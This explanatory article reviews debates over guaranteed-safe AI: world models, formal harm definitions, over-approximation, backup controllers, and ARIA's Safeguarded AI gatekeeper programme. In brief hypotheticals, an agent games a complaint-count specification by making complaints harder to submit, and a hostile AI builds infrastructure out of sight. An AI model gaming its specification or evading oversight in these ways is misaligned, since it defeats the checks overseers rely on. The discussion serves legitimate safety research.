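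Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only shifts the difficulty to showing that the world model matches the world. He would rather its advocates spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Reviewers can then check them for errors, although writing an assumption down does not make it more likely to be true.

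The dispute is partly about how strong the guarantee should be. Dickson reads the proposal as promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on the UK programme described below, replies that the specification can include probabilities and that the approach requires only a quantified limit on the risk. A limit of 1% is easier to prove than zero, but less reassuring for a machine that could produce a pandemic virus.

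### Defining harm

Even a perfect world model would not define which of its states are bad. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition of harm in which each outcome has a value from 0 to 1 and each situation has a default value representing what is normal there. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome valued below the default and some alternative action would have led to a better one.

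Suppose an agent deletes the only copy of a contract. The outcome has a value of 0.2, keeping the contract would have given 0.8, and the default is also 0.8, so the deletion is harmful. If the disk was about to fail and a careful agent could have rescued the contract, someone might set the default at 0.1 because the loss was expected. The same deletion would then cause no harm, since 0.2 is above the default. The definition is precise, but the result depends on numbers that someone has to choose. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that it would be challenging to apply in a complex world model.

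Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), builds on the proposal. Its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. This avoids the need to choose a default for every situation, but an agent can meet the limit even when a much safer plan is available. If an electricity grid has a 4% chance of a blackout without an agent and 3% with it, the agent passes a test that checks only for added risk, even if another available plan would have reduced the chance to 0.1%.

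Engineers often replace a vague idea such as harm with something they can measure. A measure that works in normal conditions may fail once an agent optimizes for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law. For example, if the specification limits the number of complaints, an agent can satisfy it by making complaints harder to submit.

Some harms are hard to specify even when everything involved is software. In the discussion of Dickson's post, one reader asks how to specify that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. Each request might be ordinary, and to rule out the bug, the proof would have to describe every server the program might reach. Omohundro proposes verifying the infrastructure so that no attacker of a specified kind can break it. This applies the any-action abstraction to the attacker, but it protects only verified systems. Another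 reader points out that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure out of sight, and Omohundro agrees that this could be a huge problem.

Ammann handles the difficulty of defining harm in general differently, by listing forbidden states for one application at a time. Outsiders can also inspect an explicit list and object to it. She thinks this can work for electricity grids and supply chains but does not consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She and Dickson largely agree about chatbots.

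AI can help write specifications, but a mistake at this stage can make the whole proof misleading. Dantas and colleagues report that on one benchmark, language models translated ordinary language into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. Newer models may do better. Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs more than with modelling and specification. According to Ammann's thesis, as AI takes over more of the proof-finding, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to check carefully.

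Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental and not just practical. Part of the argument is that the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs is NP-complete even in simplified forms. That result alone would not make verification impractical, because it applies to the hardest cases, and solvers routinely handle many instances of NP-complete problems.

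### When caution forbids everything

A model can include every real behaviour and still be useless. Suppose an agent may send a person a message, and the world model allows the person to do anything, whether or not a message arrives. The probability of harm can then be anywhere from 0 to 1 in both cases. If the specification compares the worst case after a message to the worst case without one, the two are equal and every message passes. If it compares the worst case after a message to the best case without one, every message fails, so neither comparison distinguishes a birthday greeting from a threat.

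To separate the two messages, the modellers have to narrow what the model allows the person to do. Each behaviour they remove makes the model more precise, but inclusion fails if a real person behaves that way. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could build a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Another comment on the same post calls it "risible" to think that sound approximations can be tight enough to be useful.

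Ammann accepts that the approach is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. It may still work where the actions of many people average out, as in the demand for electricity. In her biological example, a ban on everything that can enter human cells would also ban some useful gene therapies. She proposes to allow such a sequence if researchers have an antibody that can neutralise it. This would admit more useful sequences but would require a large library of antibodies.

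A backup controller can reduce how much caution restricts a machine. In an arrangement called black-box simplex, the verifier checks only that a simpler backup could still bring the system to safety after the next step or two, so it does not have to prove that the main controller is always safe. Take a car that travels at up to 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If the system decides every tenth of a second, the car moves at most 2 metres between decisions. The learned controller may do anything while the nearest stationary obstacle is more than 42 metres away, and the backup brakes once the distance falls to 42 metres. The any-action abstraction is precise enough here because it has to hold for only a tenth of a second at a time.

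The arrangement works only if the backup can still prevent the harm. The office gateway can restore a deleted draft but cannot recall a message that someone has read. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that switching an agent off is not always safe, because a car it was driving would still need a driver.

### What ARIA has built

ARIA launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with £59 million. Its two main aims were to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs. In April 2025, nine British research teams began work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

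The programme then changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained why it had cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI for the project. It probably would not have chosen any of the applicants, because it expected general AI models to soon have many of the necessary abilities. The £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, now the programme's director, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

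ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on systems that combine software with physical processes, though the existing projects continue to their scheduled end. The programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, gives the rapid advance of AI as the reason. ARIA had originally assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is spending £22 million on eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

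As of December 2026, the page reports no finished demonstration with a numerical safety guarantee. One application team studies pharmaceutical supply chains. It has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of supply chain processes, and is working with companies to build and test tools. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a research area but describes sound world models as still hard to construct.

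The programme and its critics agree most about software. Dickson expects code verification to remain worthwhile for critical systems, and Hatfield-Dodds broadly favours using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for other safety work. In an earlier American military research programme, verified components in real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Such proofs have historically required much more work as systems grow, and ARIA is betting that AI can change this before the programme ends in late 2027.
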